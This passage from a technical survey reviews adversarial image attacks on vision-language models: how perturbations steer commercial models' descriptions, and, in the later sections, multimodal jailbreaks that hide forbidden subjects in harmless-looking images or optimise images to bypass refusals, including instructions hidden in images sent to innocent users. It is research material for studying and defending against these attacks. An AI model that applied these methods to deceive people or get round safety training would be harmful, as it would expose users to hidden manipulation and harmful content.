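M-Attack runs a new search for every image. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, had already tried training a network to produce the perturbation directly. Earlier generators of this kind needed labelled targets, which limited the data they could learn from. AnyAttack uses each training picture as its own label. Write A for a picture, B for an unrelated photograph, E for a frozen CLIP encoder and F for the generator. Training adjusts F so that

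E( B + F(E(A)) ) ≈ E(A)

The encoder turns A into 512 numbers, and the generator turns these numbers into noise. Adding the noise to B should make the encoder's output for B similar to its output for A. For each altered photograph in a batch, training raises its similarity to the picture used to generate its noise and lowers its similarity to the others, much as CLIP's training does with images and captions. To get more training examples from each batch, Zhang, Ye and colleagues paired the noise patterns with the photographs in five different orders. They trained the generator for 520,000 steps on LAION-400M, which contains 400 million images from the web, and then fine-tuned it on smaller collections.

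AnyAttack's generator needs no labels for training, but the attacker must still supply a target picture. The generator takes only that picture's embedding and produces the noise in one pass, within the usual budget of 16. The noise is therefore the same whichever photograph the attacker adds it to, so the attacker can easily reuse it but can't adapt it to the photograph. That may be why Li and colleagues found AnyAttack's images easy to spot, with a template-like pattern over them.

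Additional encoders also helped in a test where a model had to judge whether a sentence fitted an image. Fine-tuning with two auxiliary encoders alongside CLIP raised the attack's success rate from 17.5% to 44.8%.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues reported that AnyAttack succeeded 31% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% on GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, compared with at most 2% for AttackVLM. They gave each model the altered image together with the target text, rather than asking it to describe the image, and counted an answer of "highly relevant" or "partially relevant" as a success. Li and colleagues later tested AnyAttack with free descriptions of 1,000 images. On GPT-4o, 41.9% of the descriptions scored above 0.3 and only 8.2% above 0.5. M-Attack did far better at both thresholds, though on Claude 3.5 AnyAttack was slightly ahead at 0.3, with 21.1% against 19.4%.

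### Steadier steps and finer matches

Random cropping makes each step of the search very noisy, a problem that M-Attack-V2 addresses. Zhao, Li and colleagues, some of whom had worked on M-Attack, compared the gradients from successive steps and found almost no similarity between them, even when the crops shared most of their pixels. With the target held fixed, the similarity of the gradients from two crops fell below 0.1 once their overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) dropped below 80%. The search still made progress on average despite this noise.

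They give two reasons for the unstable gradients. CLIP's encoders divide the image into patches along a fixed grid, so moving a crop by a few pixels changes which pixels fall into which patch, and the gradient changes as a result. ResNet-50, an older kind of network without such a grid, had much steadier gradients. M-Attack also crops the target image at random, so one crop might show a dog and the next mostly the lawn behind it, which changes the target embedding.

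M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from K crops of the photograph before each step, with K = 10. If σ² is the variance of a single gradient and ρ the average correlation between the noise in two crops, the variance of the average is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

With ten crops and no correlation, the variance falls to a tenth of the original. With a correlation of 0.1, it falls only to 0.19, and each further crop helps less. V2 makes only mild changes to the target image and adds two similar pictures from a public collection as extra targets with a smaller weight. It also carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps and uses four CLIP surrogates, chosen for their different patch sizes.

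These changes raised the similarity between successive gradients from near zero to about 0.2. Success on Claude 3.7 with extended thinking reached 67%, nearly twice M-Attack's 35%, and success on GPT-4o reached 99%. V2 did better with 100 steps than M-Attack did with 500, but it didn't use less computation, because 100 steps with ten crops each need 1,000 crops. It is harder to judge how much each change contributed. Removing the averaging cut success on GPT-6 Luna from 58% to 44%, but elsewhere the paper reports 76% for the full attack on the same model.

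A second line of work changes which embeddings the attack compares. A CLIP image encoder produces one summary embedding for the whole image and a separate embedding for each patch. M-Attack uses only the summary. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) introduced FOA-Attack, which also compares the patch embeddings. It groups each image's patch embeddings into clusters and gives each cluster a share of the total weight. It then uses optimal transport to match all the weight in the altered image to all the weight in the target, with the lowest total dissimilarity between matched clusters. The attack changes the pixels to reduce that total. On five closed models, FOA-Attack's success rate was 6.5 to 12.6 percentage points higher than M-Attack's, with the same threshold of 0.3.

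Requiring everything to match can mislead the search. If the target contains sky and the photograph doesn't, some cluster still has to pair with the sky, and the resulting gradient may follow an accidental resemblance. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement for clusters without a good counterpart. Its attack, IAU-FOA, also varies brightness and colour balance during the search, and its surrogates include two encoders from outside the CLIP family.

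### Choosing where to spend the budget

Altering unimportant parts of an image may make it look worse without changing the model's answer. M-Attack chooses regions at random. SAGA, an attack by Kwak and colleagues, chooses them with an attention map, which shows how strongly a language model draws on each image patch as it generates text. The map comes from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that describes the original photograph once before the attack begins, and SAGA needs no access to the victim model.

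Kwak and colleagues first checked whether attention shows where an image is vulnerable. They applied one small adversarial change to each of 1,000 random regions and found that changes in regions with high attention tended to affect the attack's score more. They then considered how attacking the most attended region affects the others. Attention weights add up to 1, so if one region loses attention, others must gain it. Suppose three regions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an attack cuts the first to 0.2. If the other two are otherwise unchanged, they share the freed 0.3 in proportion to their original weights, rising to 0.48 and 0.32. The second region now has the most attention, so the attack should target it next.

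Measurements supported this only roughly. After an attack on the top tenth of patches, their average attention fell by half. It rose by 43% for the next tenth and 28% for the rest, whereas a strictly proportional split would have raised both by the same percentage. Kwak and colleagues present the calculation as a reason for their ordering, not as a prediction of how attention changes throughout an attack.

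SAGA works through ten stages. The first covers the most attended tenth of the patches, the second the top fifth, and so on until the last covers the whole image. Each stage has three regions, and each region gets ten of the 300 steps, with random crops inside it as in M-Attack. At a success threshold of 0.5, SAGA succeeded in 49% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67% on GPT-4.1, compared with 36% and 57% for M-Attack. It also changed the pixels about 15% less on average.

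Kwak and colleagues' control experiments suggest that attention explains only part of the gain. When they kept the ten stages but chose regions at random, success on Gemini 2.5 Flash was still 47.2%, and with the least attended regions it was 46.2%. Most of the 13-point advantage over M-Attack on that model therefore remained without attention guidance. The order of the regions mattered more on some victim models. On the largest Qwen3-VL model, SAGA's order gave 63% and a random order of the same regions 48%, but on Gemini even the reverse order did as well as SAGA's. Averaged over four victim models, the random and reverse orders reached 41% and 40%, about the same as M-Attack's 42%.

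SAGA also differs from M-Attack in using a sentence as its target. The judge compared the victims' answers with that sentence, which may favour an attack optimised directly towards it. Even so, text matching evidently works much better on crops than it did on whole images in AttackVLM. This is consistent with the earlier method being weak partly because it maximised a single score for the whole image.

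### The attacks side by side

All five attacks in the table have the same budget, but their targets, surrogates and definitions of success differ. AnyAttack and M-Attack are the only two whose listed commercial victims all date from 2024 and 2025.

| Attack | External target | Surrogates | Budget | Commercial victims | Counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | a picture | CLIP ViT-B/32 and two auxiliary encoders | 16 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | model rates the target text highly or partially relevant |
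| M-Attack | a picture | three CLIP encoders | 16 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | similarity above 0.3 |
| M-Attack-V2 | a picture and two similar ones | four CLIP encoders | 16 | GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, Claude 3.7 to Sonnet 5.5, and others | similarity above 0.3 |
| SAGA | a sentence | three CLIP encoders, with Qwen3-VL-8B for attention | 16 | GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 2.5 to 3.8 Flash, Grok 4 Fast | similarity above 0.5 |
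| IAU-FOA | a picture | three CLIP encoders, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 | 16 | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 to 3.7 | similarity of at least 0.5 |

Jia and colleagues came closest to an equal comparison. They tested the picture-based attacks in the table with the same five surrogates, 1,000 image pairs and threshold of 0.5. On average over six commercial models, AnyAttack succeeded in 0.6% of attempts, M-Attack in 34.8%, M-Attack-V2 in 53.7% and IAU-FOA in 75.0%. The attacks used the same surrogates, so the way the search uses them evidently makes a large difference. The size of IAU-FOA's lead is less certain, because Jia and colleagues chose its settings by testing them on the same six models.

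The ranking of close competitors also depends on who runs the test. In Jia and colleagues' tests, MPCAttack, another 2026 attack that combines different kinds of encoder, averaged 58.9% to M-Attack-V2's 53.7%. When Zhao, Li and colleagues gave M-Attack-V2 the two non-CLIP surrogates that MPCAttack uses, it scored 73% on GPT-6 Astra to MPCAttack's 48%.

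## How do later attacks use text guidance?

The extra detail in a target picture can also hinder the attack. If the target is "a dog", Stable Diffusion adds a breed, a pose and a background, and the attack uses part of its perturbation budget to reproduce them. Matching the text alone avoids this problem, but it worked poorly in AttackVLM. Later attacks therefore combine text with a target picture, or use text to choose which part of the photograph to change.

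*Text-Guided Gradient Refinement* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how M-Attack can pick up the wrong details. In one example, the target sentence was "A luggage cart topped with lots of luggage". When M-Attack used only a generated picture of the cart as its target, the victim model described a sailboat's mast and rigging against a blue sky, with a faint, distorted cityscape. Huang and colleagues trace the cityscape to the picture's background. When they added the sentence as a second target, the victim described a "futuristic, stylized blue luggage cart". In another example, adding the target sentence brought back a fire hydrant that M-Attack had lost, although the victim mentioned yellow hydrants instead of the red one in the sentence.

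### When the picture and the sentence disagree

Their attack, TGGR, uses the same three CLIP surrogates as M-Attack and a budget of 16. At each step it computes two gradients. One, gI, raises the image's similarity to the generated picture, and the other, gT, raises its similarity to the sentence. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

g = α · gI + (1 − α) · gT

Huang and colleagues tried a range of weights and measured how well BLIP-2's answers matched the target text. The match was best at α = 0.7, which weights the picture at 0.7 and the sentence at 0.3.

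The two gradients often conflict, meaning their cosine similarity is negative and a small step along one undoes some progress along the other. Huang and colleagues counted these conflicts in 200 images during an attack with the 0.7/0.3 mix.

| Step | Images with a conflict | Average cosine similarity of the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 (15.5%) | 0.267 |
| 150 | 153 (76.5%) | −0.148 |
| 299 | 167 (83.5%) | −0.204 |

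Huang and colleagues suggest that the search begins with broad content that the picture and the sentence share, then turns to textures and other fine details that only the picture contains. They treat the growing conflict between picture and sentence as direct evidence that irrelevant details harm the attack.

But the conflict would grow even if the picture had no irrelevant details. Because of the modality gap, even a perfect picture of the sentence would be a different target from the sentence itself. Unless the budget stops it first, a search with two targets settles where 0.7gI + 0.3gT = 0, and the two gradients there point in exactly opposite directions. In the same way, two towns lie in roughly the same direction for a traveller far away from both, but in opposite directions for someone standing between them. The success rates are better evidence for the value of text.

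TGGR treats the sentence as the real goal and removes only the part of the picture's gradient that opposes it:

if gI · gT < 0:  gI′ = gI − [ (gI · gT) / ‖gT‖² ] · gT
otherwise:  gI′ = gI
then:  g = α · gI′ + (1 − α) · gT

Suppose a two-pixel image has an image gradient of (3, −1) and a text gradient of (0, 1). Following the image gradient would darken the second pixel, while following the text gradient would brighten it. Plain mixing gives 0.7 · (3, −1) + 0.3 · (0, 1) = (2.1, −0.4), which darkens the second pixel, against the text gradient. The inner product of the two gradients is −1, so TGGR subtracts −1 · (0, 1) from the image gradient and gets (3, 0). The corrected mix is (2.1, 0.3), which brightens the second pixel. The first pixel changes as before because the text gradient there is zero.

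Huang and colleagues point out that the corrected mix can never oppose the text gradient, but the attack's step still can, because the attack uses only the signs of the mix, as PGD does. Suppose that the text gradient is (1, 1, 1) and the corrected image gradient is (2, −1, −1). The mix is (1.7, −0.4, −0.4), and its dot product with the text gradient is positive (1.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.9). The signs of the mix are (1, −1, −1), and a step in that direction lowers the similarity to the text, since its dot product with the text gradient is negative (1 − 1 − 1 = −1).

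The correction still helped in practice. The table compares four versions of the attack on GPT-4o, using M-Attack's success threshold of 0.3. The picture-only version is equivalent to M-Attack.

| Guidance | Success on GPT-4o | CLIP score of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| picture only | 82% | 0.567 |
| sentence only | 74% | 0.554 |
| plain mix | 92% | 0.590 |
| mix with the conflict removed | 96% | 0.610 |

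Most of the gain came from adding the sentence, and the correction added four percentage points. Those four points may represent only two images, because every success rate in the paper is an even whole number, as one would expect if the judge had scored 50 images and not 200. The CLIP scores rose in the same order, which makes chance a less likely explanation. On the other victim models, the full attack's lead over M-Attack was smaller: 86% against 80% on Gemini 2.0, 90% against 84% on LLaVA, and 82% against 80% on BLIP-2.

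### A new caption at every step

TGGR keeps the same target sentence throughout the search, whereas Chain of Attack, an earlier method by Xie and colleagues, uses text that changes with the image. At every step, a small captioning model called ClipCap describes the altered photograph, and the attack combines the photograph's embedding with the new caption's embedding. In one published example, the captions change from describing a bird in a park to describing two boys playing baseball.

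Chain of Attack needs a great deal of outside help. Before the search begins, one model captions the original photograph and Stable Diffusion draws the target sentence. GPT-4 shortens the sentence to what a picture can show, so that a girl "taking tennis lesson to learn how to play" loses the last five words. The attack then has three pairs of image and text: the original, the target and the current attempt. It turns each pair into one embedding,

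F = α · E(image) + (1 − α) · T(text)

where E and T are the surrogate's image and text encoders. Leaving aside a margin term, the objective is

choose δ to maximise cos( F_current, F_target ) − β · cos( F_current, F_original )

The second term pushes the attempt away from the original, but because β is below 1, this push is weaker than the pull towards the target.

The caption has limited influence on the search. Because it consists of words, no gradient can pass through it back to the pixels, so it only shifts the combined embedding that the attack uses to calculate its next step. In a test on UniDiffuser, Xie and colleagues started with plain image matching, which had a 90.0% success rate, and added the other parts one at a time. The rate rose to 90.6% with combined embeddings, to 91.7% with a new caption at every step, and to 94.2% with the push away from the original.

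These rates include half points for merely wrong answers. Xie and colleagues also report the share of answers that were wrong in either way. Subtracting that share from twice the success rate gives the share of complete successes.

| Victim | Reported success, image matching | Reported success, Chain of Attack | Complete successes, image matching | Complete successes, Chain of Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
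| ViECap | 76.6% | 98.4% | 67.4% | 97.3% |
| SmallCap | 47.1% | 56.8% | 42.0% | 47.1% |
| UniDiffuser | 90.0% | 94.2% | 81.6% | 89.5% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 2.6% | 14.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA, 13 billion parameters | 3.6% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

On the smaller LLaVA, Chain of Attack produced the target description no more often than image matching did. Its success score was more than five times as high, but nearly all of that score came from answers that were wrong without matching the target. On ViECap and UniDiffuser, Chain of Attack did produce the target description more often.

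The comparison also favours Chain of Attack because its scores in the main results match those for the best value of α on each victim. An attacker who couldn't test the victim beforehand wouldn't know which value to choose, and the best value varied widely. It was 0.7 for SmallCap and 0.1 for ViECap, where the text therefore had nine times the weight of the image. On ViECap, the CLIP score rose from 0.767 to 0.823 as α fell from 0.9 to 0.1, compared with 0.754 for plain image matching.

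Later tests by other groups were less favourable. Wang and colleagues found that Chain of Attack caused wrong answers more often than image matching did on all six open models they tested, but produced the target less often on five of them. On LLaVA, it produced the target in 42.4% of attempts, against 61.0% for image matching. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested Chain of Attack on ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. It succeeded in 0.6% of attempts on average, against 36.2% for M-Attack. However, Chain of Attack used only one CLIP surrogate in that test and M-Attack used three, so the result is weak evidence about the value of changing captions.

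### Matching before the last layer

An encoder processes an image in a series of layers, and most attacks compare only the output of the last one. Wang and colleagues' SGHA-Attack also compares the outputs of earlier layers. A version that matches the image to a sentence at several layers did much better than plain text matching, and the full attack uses pictures as well.

It begins with a pool of pictures that Stable Diffusion generates from the target sentence. The attack keeps the five that the surrogate rates closest to the sentence and aims at all of them together, which should make it less dependent on the accidental details of any one picture. With c₁ to c₅ for their similarities to the sentence, the weight of picture k is

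wₖ = exp(cₖ / τ) / Σ exp(cⱼ / τ)

Wang and colleagues set τ to 5, which makes the weights almost equal, although they describe the result as emphasising the most relevant pictures. If the five similarities lie between 0.30 and 0.35, the most similar picture gets only about 1% more weight than the least similar, so the target is effectively a plain average. Any benefit must come from choosing five good pictures and using all of them. On UniDiffuser, the CLIP score rose from 0.742 with one picture to 0.771 with five, then fell slightly with more.

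For the surrogate CLIP ViT-B/32, the attack also compares the photograph with the pictures at layers 7, 9 and 11, using both the summary embedding and the average of the patch embeddings. The average ignores position, so an object doesn't have to appear in the same place in both images. The attack also passes each layer's summary embedding through CLIP's final projection, which normally makes images and texts comparable, and matches the result to the sentence at the corresponding layer of the text encoder. Wang and colleagues found that layers spread over the second half of the encoder worked better than the last few layers.

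The table shows the targeted success rate as they added these parts to plain text matching.

| Added to text matching at the last layer | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 48.2% | 70.6% | 27.6% |
| pictures at the last layer | 83.2% | 83.3% | 66.1% |
| pictures at earlier layers | 84.9% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| pictures at the last and earlier layers | 88.8% | 95.7% | 96.2% |
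| pictures at the last and earlier layers, sentence at earlier layers | 89.4% | 94.7% | 96.4% |

Matching pictures at earlier layers made the largest difference on BLIP-2 and LLaVA. When the attack already did this, also matching the sentence at earlier layers changed the result by at most one percentage point. All the versions matched the sentence at the last layer, so the table doesn't show how much weaker the attack would be without any text.

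The complete attack beat image matching on all six open models. Its targeted success rate ranged from 73.4% on LLaVA-NeXT, where image matching reached 15.6%, to 96.4% on LLaVA. For commercial models, Wang and colleagues combined it with M-Attack's method and tested the combination on 100 image-sentence pairs. With a budget of 16, the combined attack succeeded in 79% of attempts on GPT-4o, 67% on Gemini 2.0 and 26% on Claude 3.5, compared with 47%, 45% and 7% for M-Attack. With a budget of 8 and a third as many steps, its success rates were 20%, 8% and 3%.

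Nie and colleagues' O-Attack, from September 2026, makes more use of text. To decide which layers to match, they measured how similarly CLIP's layers arrange the same 1,000 images and captions. Image and text layers agreed across a block near the end of the two encoders, and some pairs before the last layer agreed at least as well as the final pair. Matching the early layers, which lack this agreement, would mostly add noise, so O-Attack matches only late layers, such as the last four image layers and last two text layers of CLIP ViT-B/32.

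An AI model writes five captions for the original photograph and five for the target picture. The attack makes the image more similar to the target picture and, as a second goal, increases how much more similar it is to the target captions than to the original ones. Throughout the search, it switches off random parts of the surrogate models, and the limit on how much it can switch off gradually rises. It also penalises changes that work on only some of the surrogates or crops.

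O-Attack succeeded in 77.1% of attempts on average across the ten commercial models, using M-Attack's three surrogates, a budget of 16 and a threshold of 0.5. M-Attack-V2, the best of the older attacks in that test, succeeded in 65.5%. Nie and colleagues also ran O-Attack without text on six of the models, and its average success fell from 81.4% to 64.2%. But in a simpler version without the late image layers or the random switching, adding text raised success only from 59.8% to 60.7%. Text evidently helps much more when the rest of the attack provides many different views of the surrogates. The reduced versions' rates for each model are all whole numbers, which suggests that they come from about 100 images each, but a loss of 17 points over six models is too large to be explained by a small sample.

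### Changing one object

The attacks above try to replace the content of the whole photograph. An attacker might instead want a model to mistake the dog for a cat but still describe the sofa and the room correctly. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing attacks are bad at this because they rely on entangled features, which are embeddings that mix the content of one patch with that of others.

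The mixing happens in the encoder's attention blocks. Each block computes three lists of numbers for every patch, called the query, the key and the value. The queries and keys determine how much each patch draws on the others, and the patch's new embedding is a weighted sum of all the values. A patch that shows a dog's ear may therefore end up with information about the lawn. V-Attack works on the values in the last block, before the block sums them. These values are less entangled than the ordinary patch embeddings, but they still carry some context because earlier blocks have already mixed the patches. In one example, the highest similarity to the word "dog" was 0.22 among the ordinary patch embeddings and 0.28 among the values. The values also showed much more clearly where the dog was.

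V-Attack needs no target picture, only a source word for the object and a target word for its replacement. It first applies an extra round of attention to the values, which strengthens features that similar patches share. It then uses the source word to find the object. If vᵢ is the value for patch i and s(vᵢ, word) its similarity to a word, the attack selects every patch for which

s(vᵢ, source) > ½ · ( highest similarity + lowest similarity )

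If four patches have similarities of 0.10, 0.14, 0.26 and 0.30 to "dog", the threshold is 0.20 and the attack selects the last two. For the selected patches only, it then maximises

Σ [ s(vᵢ, target) − s(vᵢ, source) ]

The search uses random crops and three CLIP surrogates, and it repeats the selection at every step. Only the score is limited to the object, so the attack may also alter background pixels if that helps to change the selected values.

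To compare V-Attack with whole-image attacks, Nie and colleagues took 300 photographs from MS-COCO. GPT-4o picked the main object in each one and a replacement from the same broad category, such as a lion for a bear or a burger for a pizza. The attacks targeted LLaVA, InternVL, DeepSeek-VL and GPT-4o. Each model described every photograph in one sentence and answered three questions about the main object, none of which named it.

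| Attack | Average score, descriptions | Average score, questions |
|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 0.273 | 0.270 |
| M-Attack | 0.450 | 0.411 |
| V-Attack | 0.567 | 0.560 |

AttackVLM's image matching did far worse, with scores between 0.039 and 0.125 for the descriptions. *V-Attack* calls all these figures success rates, but its supplement shows that they are average scores. An answer gets 1 point if it mentions the target object and not the original, 0 if it mentions the original and not the target, and 0.5 in every other case. An attack that merely made the object unrecognisable would therefore score 0.5. V-Attack's score of 0.567 for descriptions could mean that it completely replaced the object in anywhere from 13% to 57% of cases. Different AI judges gave nearly the same scores, but they all applied this rule, so their agreement doesn't show how often the attack replaced the object.

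The judge also ignores the rest of the answer. An attack that turned the whole scene into a picture of a lion would get full marks for replacing the bear. This makes the low scores of the whole-image attacks more convincing, since they didn't have to preserve the background. But the test therefore doesn't measure V-Attack's precision. The evidence for its precision comes from individual examples, such as a photograph in which GPT-4o reported an apple but still correctly described the black office telephone beside it.

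Nie and colleagues also cite a success rate below 10% for changing three concepts at once, and they attribute it to Li and colleagues' work on M-Attack. But M-Attack matched all the keywords more than 10% of the time on some victim models. Its rates also come from attempts to replace whole scenes, so they don't show how hard it is to edit three chosen objects.

Finding the object seems to matter more than the choice of features. On DeepSeek-VL, V-Attack's score for questions fell from 0.636 to 0.463 when it targeted all patches instead of only the selected ones, and to 0.521 without the extra round of attention. A version that selected patches in the same way but used ordinary patch embeddings did worse than V-Attack on every model, which supports using values. In a larger test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, V-Attack scored only 0.07 to 0.10 higher than an attack on all the ordinary patch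 embeddings, depending on the victim model.

V-Attack also worked on newer commercial models, though with lower scores on some of them. For descriptions, it scored 0.534 on GPT-5, 0.453 on Gemini 2.5 and 0.263 on Claude 4. On OpenAI's reasoning model o3, it scored 0.589 for descriptions but only 0.378 for questions. In one published example, o3 misidentified a dog as a cat after generating a plan to identify the animal by its biological characteristics and analysing the picture for 12 seconds.

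## What happens when a harmless-looking image is made to resemble harmful content?

An attacker who can make a photograph of a dog resemble a boat to a model can also make it resemble something the model should refuse to discuss. *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) uses this to split a forbidden request between text and image. The text asks a vague question about the image, which supplies the forbidden subject. A person checking both sees a bland question and an ordinary image, but the language model receives the question together with an embedding of the harmful subject.

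The attack exploits a gap in safety training. Developers trained language models to refuse harmful text before connecting vision encoders to them. A model that refuses a forbidden subject in text may therefore not refuse it when it comes through the encoder.

### Four kinds of harmful target

Write h for the embedding of the harmful target. With E, x and δ again standing for the encoder, the original image and the change, the objective is

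choose δ to minimise ‖ E(x + δ) − h ‖

where the bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. This is nearly the same as the cosine similarity that most image-matching attacks maximise. For two embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so a similarity of 0.98 corresponds to a distance of 0.2. For embeddings of other lengths, the distance also depends on how well the lengths match.

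Like Zini and colleagues' attack, the search uses only the encoder. If CLIP produces the same output for two images, LLaVA's language model cannot tell them apart.

Shayegani and colleagues compared four ways of obtaining the embedding h. One used CLIP's text encoder to embed harmful words. The other three used its image encoder to embed a picture of the printed words, a picture of the harmful subject, or a picture containing both. They tested the resulting images in eight categories of content that OpenAI prohibits, and three volunteers judged the answers without seeing the inputs.

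| Target | Success on LLaVA | Success on LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| words, through the text encoder | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| a picture of printed words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| a picture of the subject | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| a picture of both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

Matching a target image also worked better than matching a target text in AttackVLM, but by a much smaller margin. Extra visual detail can't account for the larger difference here, because a picture of a few printed words worked as well as a picture of the subject, even though it adds hardly any detail to the words. Shayegani and colleagues suspect that the modality gap is the cause, and later experiments on captioning programs are consistent with that.

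The failure of the text targets also serves as a control. Those attacks paired the same vague questions with altered images and produced almost no harmful answers, so the questions alone did not cause the high rates in the other rows.

The experiment covered 6,400 answers but far fewer images. Each category had eight images for the four kinds of target, so each figure in the table probably comes from about 16 images, with many answers to each. That is enough to establish the difference between 1% and 60%, but not to rank the three kinds of picture. Automatic toxicity scores separated them more clearly. On LLaMA-Adapter V2, answers to images that matched both words and subject scored 46.7 out of 100 on Perspective, a service that rates how offensive a text is, while answers to images that matched printed words alone scored 33.2.

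LLaMA-Adapter V2 was harder to attack, but Shayegani and colleagues warn against calling it safer. It is worse at understanding images in general, so it may have missed some of the hidden subjects. If so, a model that understands images better could be easier to attack in this way.

Another group later obtained similar results with different requests. In *PBI-Attack*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured success rates between 81.8% and 85.4% for Jailbreak in Pieces on MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA.

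### How much does the disguise contribute?

Jailbreak in Pieces moves the harmful subject out of the text and hides it in a harmless-looking picture. The first step alone may be enough to get past many refusals. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, tested LLaVA-1.5 with vague questions and undisguised harmful pictures, and 67.0% of the attempts succeeded. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the result suggests that matching the embedding mainly hides the subject from people and image filters, while splitting the request between text and image accounts for much of the attack's success against the model.

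Even a blank image can also weaken refusals. When Wei and colleagues added one to openly harmful requests, LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful answers rose by 28 percentage points. A fair test of an adversarial image therefore needs to compare it with an ordinary image rather than with no image.

The disguise matters more when the person using the model is the victim. Shayegani and colleagues also hid instructions in images that an innocent user might receive as an attachment or a sticker. The user asked for help with an everyday text, such as an email to an employer, and the model included the attacker's content in its reply. This happened in 75% to 81% of attempts on LLaVA and 36% to 42% on LLaMA-Adapter V2, depending on the kind of target picture. The attack rarely got the model to reveal its own instructions.

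An attacker can reuse one of these images with several vague questions, and the answers sometimes went beyond the target picture's content. But each image is tied to a particular subject, so a very different request needs a new image.

### Harmful text as the guide

A second family of attacks has no harmful picture to imitate. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, collected 66 derogatory sentences and searched for an image that made the model likely to generate them. With y₁ to y₆₆ for the sentences and p for the probability that the model assigns to a text, their objective is

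choose x′ to minimise Σ −log p( yᵢ | x′ )

This attack requires white-box access, and the finished image doesn't stand for any object. Qi and colleagues compare the attack to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a frozen language model to a task by adjusting its input. Here the task is producing harmful text. The user then states the forbidden request openly, so a text filter could catch it, unlike the vague questions in Jailbreak in Pieces.

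Qi and colleagues paired their images with 40 harmful instructions and checked MiniGPT-4's answers by hand. The table shows how often the model complied.

| Category | Ordinary image | Adversarial image, budget of 16 | Adversarial image, no budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% |
| disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% |
| violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
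| hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The 66 sentences insulted groups of people and humanity as a whole. They contained no disinformation or help with crimes, so the increases in those two categories show that the image did more than make the model repeat the sentences. But MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of such requests when given an ordinary picture, so the attack had weak safeguards to overcome. The percentages for hostility to humanity may also come from only three instructions, each answered ten times.

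A text attack with the same objective worked less well than the image attack. It took about 12 times as much computation, and for violence and crime it produced fewer harmful answers than the ordinary image did. Pixels can change by small amounts in any direction, but a text search has to replace whole words or word fragments. Qi and colleagues note that better text searches might narrow the difference.

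They also tried to clean the images by adding noise and then restoring them with an image generator. For the image without a budget, this cut the share of toxic outputs from 66% to between 31% and 34%, about the same as for an ordinary picture. The image with a budget of 16, the least visibly altered of the adversarial images, was the hardest to clean reliably. Only one of the three noise levels brought its share close to that range, and the other two lowered it from 54% to no less than 48%.

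### A harmful starting point

PBI-Attack uses the same collection of harmful sentences but does not need the victim's internals. It first prepares an image on a surrogate LVLM. With T for the toxicity of the surrogate's answer, h and g for its image and text features, and λ for a weight, the objective is

choose x′ to minimise Σ [ −T(x′, yᵢ) + λ‖ h(x′) − g(yᵢ) ‖ ]

The first term rewards images that lead to toxic answers, and the second pulls the image's features towards those of the harmful sentences. Cheng and colleagues call the result a prior, because the attack starts from it. They then query the victim model, try changes to the text and the image in turn, and keep the changes that a toxicity classifier scores highest.

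PBI-Attack succeeded in an average of 92.5% of attempts on three open models and 67.3% on Gemini, GPT-4 and Qwen-VL, which the attackers could only query. Cheng and colleagues also started the attack from random noise, which shows how much the harmful starting point contributes.

| Victim | No attack | Random start | Harmful prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.9% | 74.4% | 94.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 28.4% | 73.7% | 93.2% |
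| LLaVA | 15.0% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Gemini | 18.2% | 52.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4 | 13.4% | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen-VL | 15.6% | 50.6% | 67.1% |

The prior added between 15 and 21 percentage points, but the queries alone achieved more than that. The comparison doesn't separate the two terms of the objective, so it isn't evidence that pulling an image towards harmful sentences works. Shayegani and colleagues had found that approach almost useless. PBI-Attack also rewrites the text, so only part of its success comes from the image.

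PBI-Attack is slow to prepare because of its prior and its queries. Preparing it for MiniGPT-4 took 28 hours, about three times as long as Qi and colleagues' method. When both had ten hours, their success rates were almost equal, at 83.3% and 82.3%. The commercial models, all from 2023, were also easy to make safer. A standing instruction to observe safety guidelines and refuse risky requests cut PBI-Attack's success rate from 63.2% to 18.4% on GPT-4 and from 71.7% to 27.6% on Gemini.

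### Why toxic text can be a poor guide

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, argue that objectives like Qi and colleagues' teach the image the wrong thing. A language model generates a sentence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For a harmful sentence with tokens t₀ to t_N, the objective therefore adds up terms of the form

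−log p( tₖ | t₀, …, tₖ₋₁, image )

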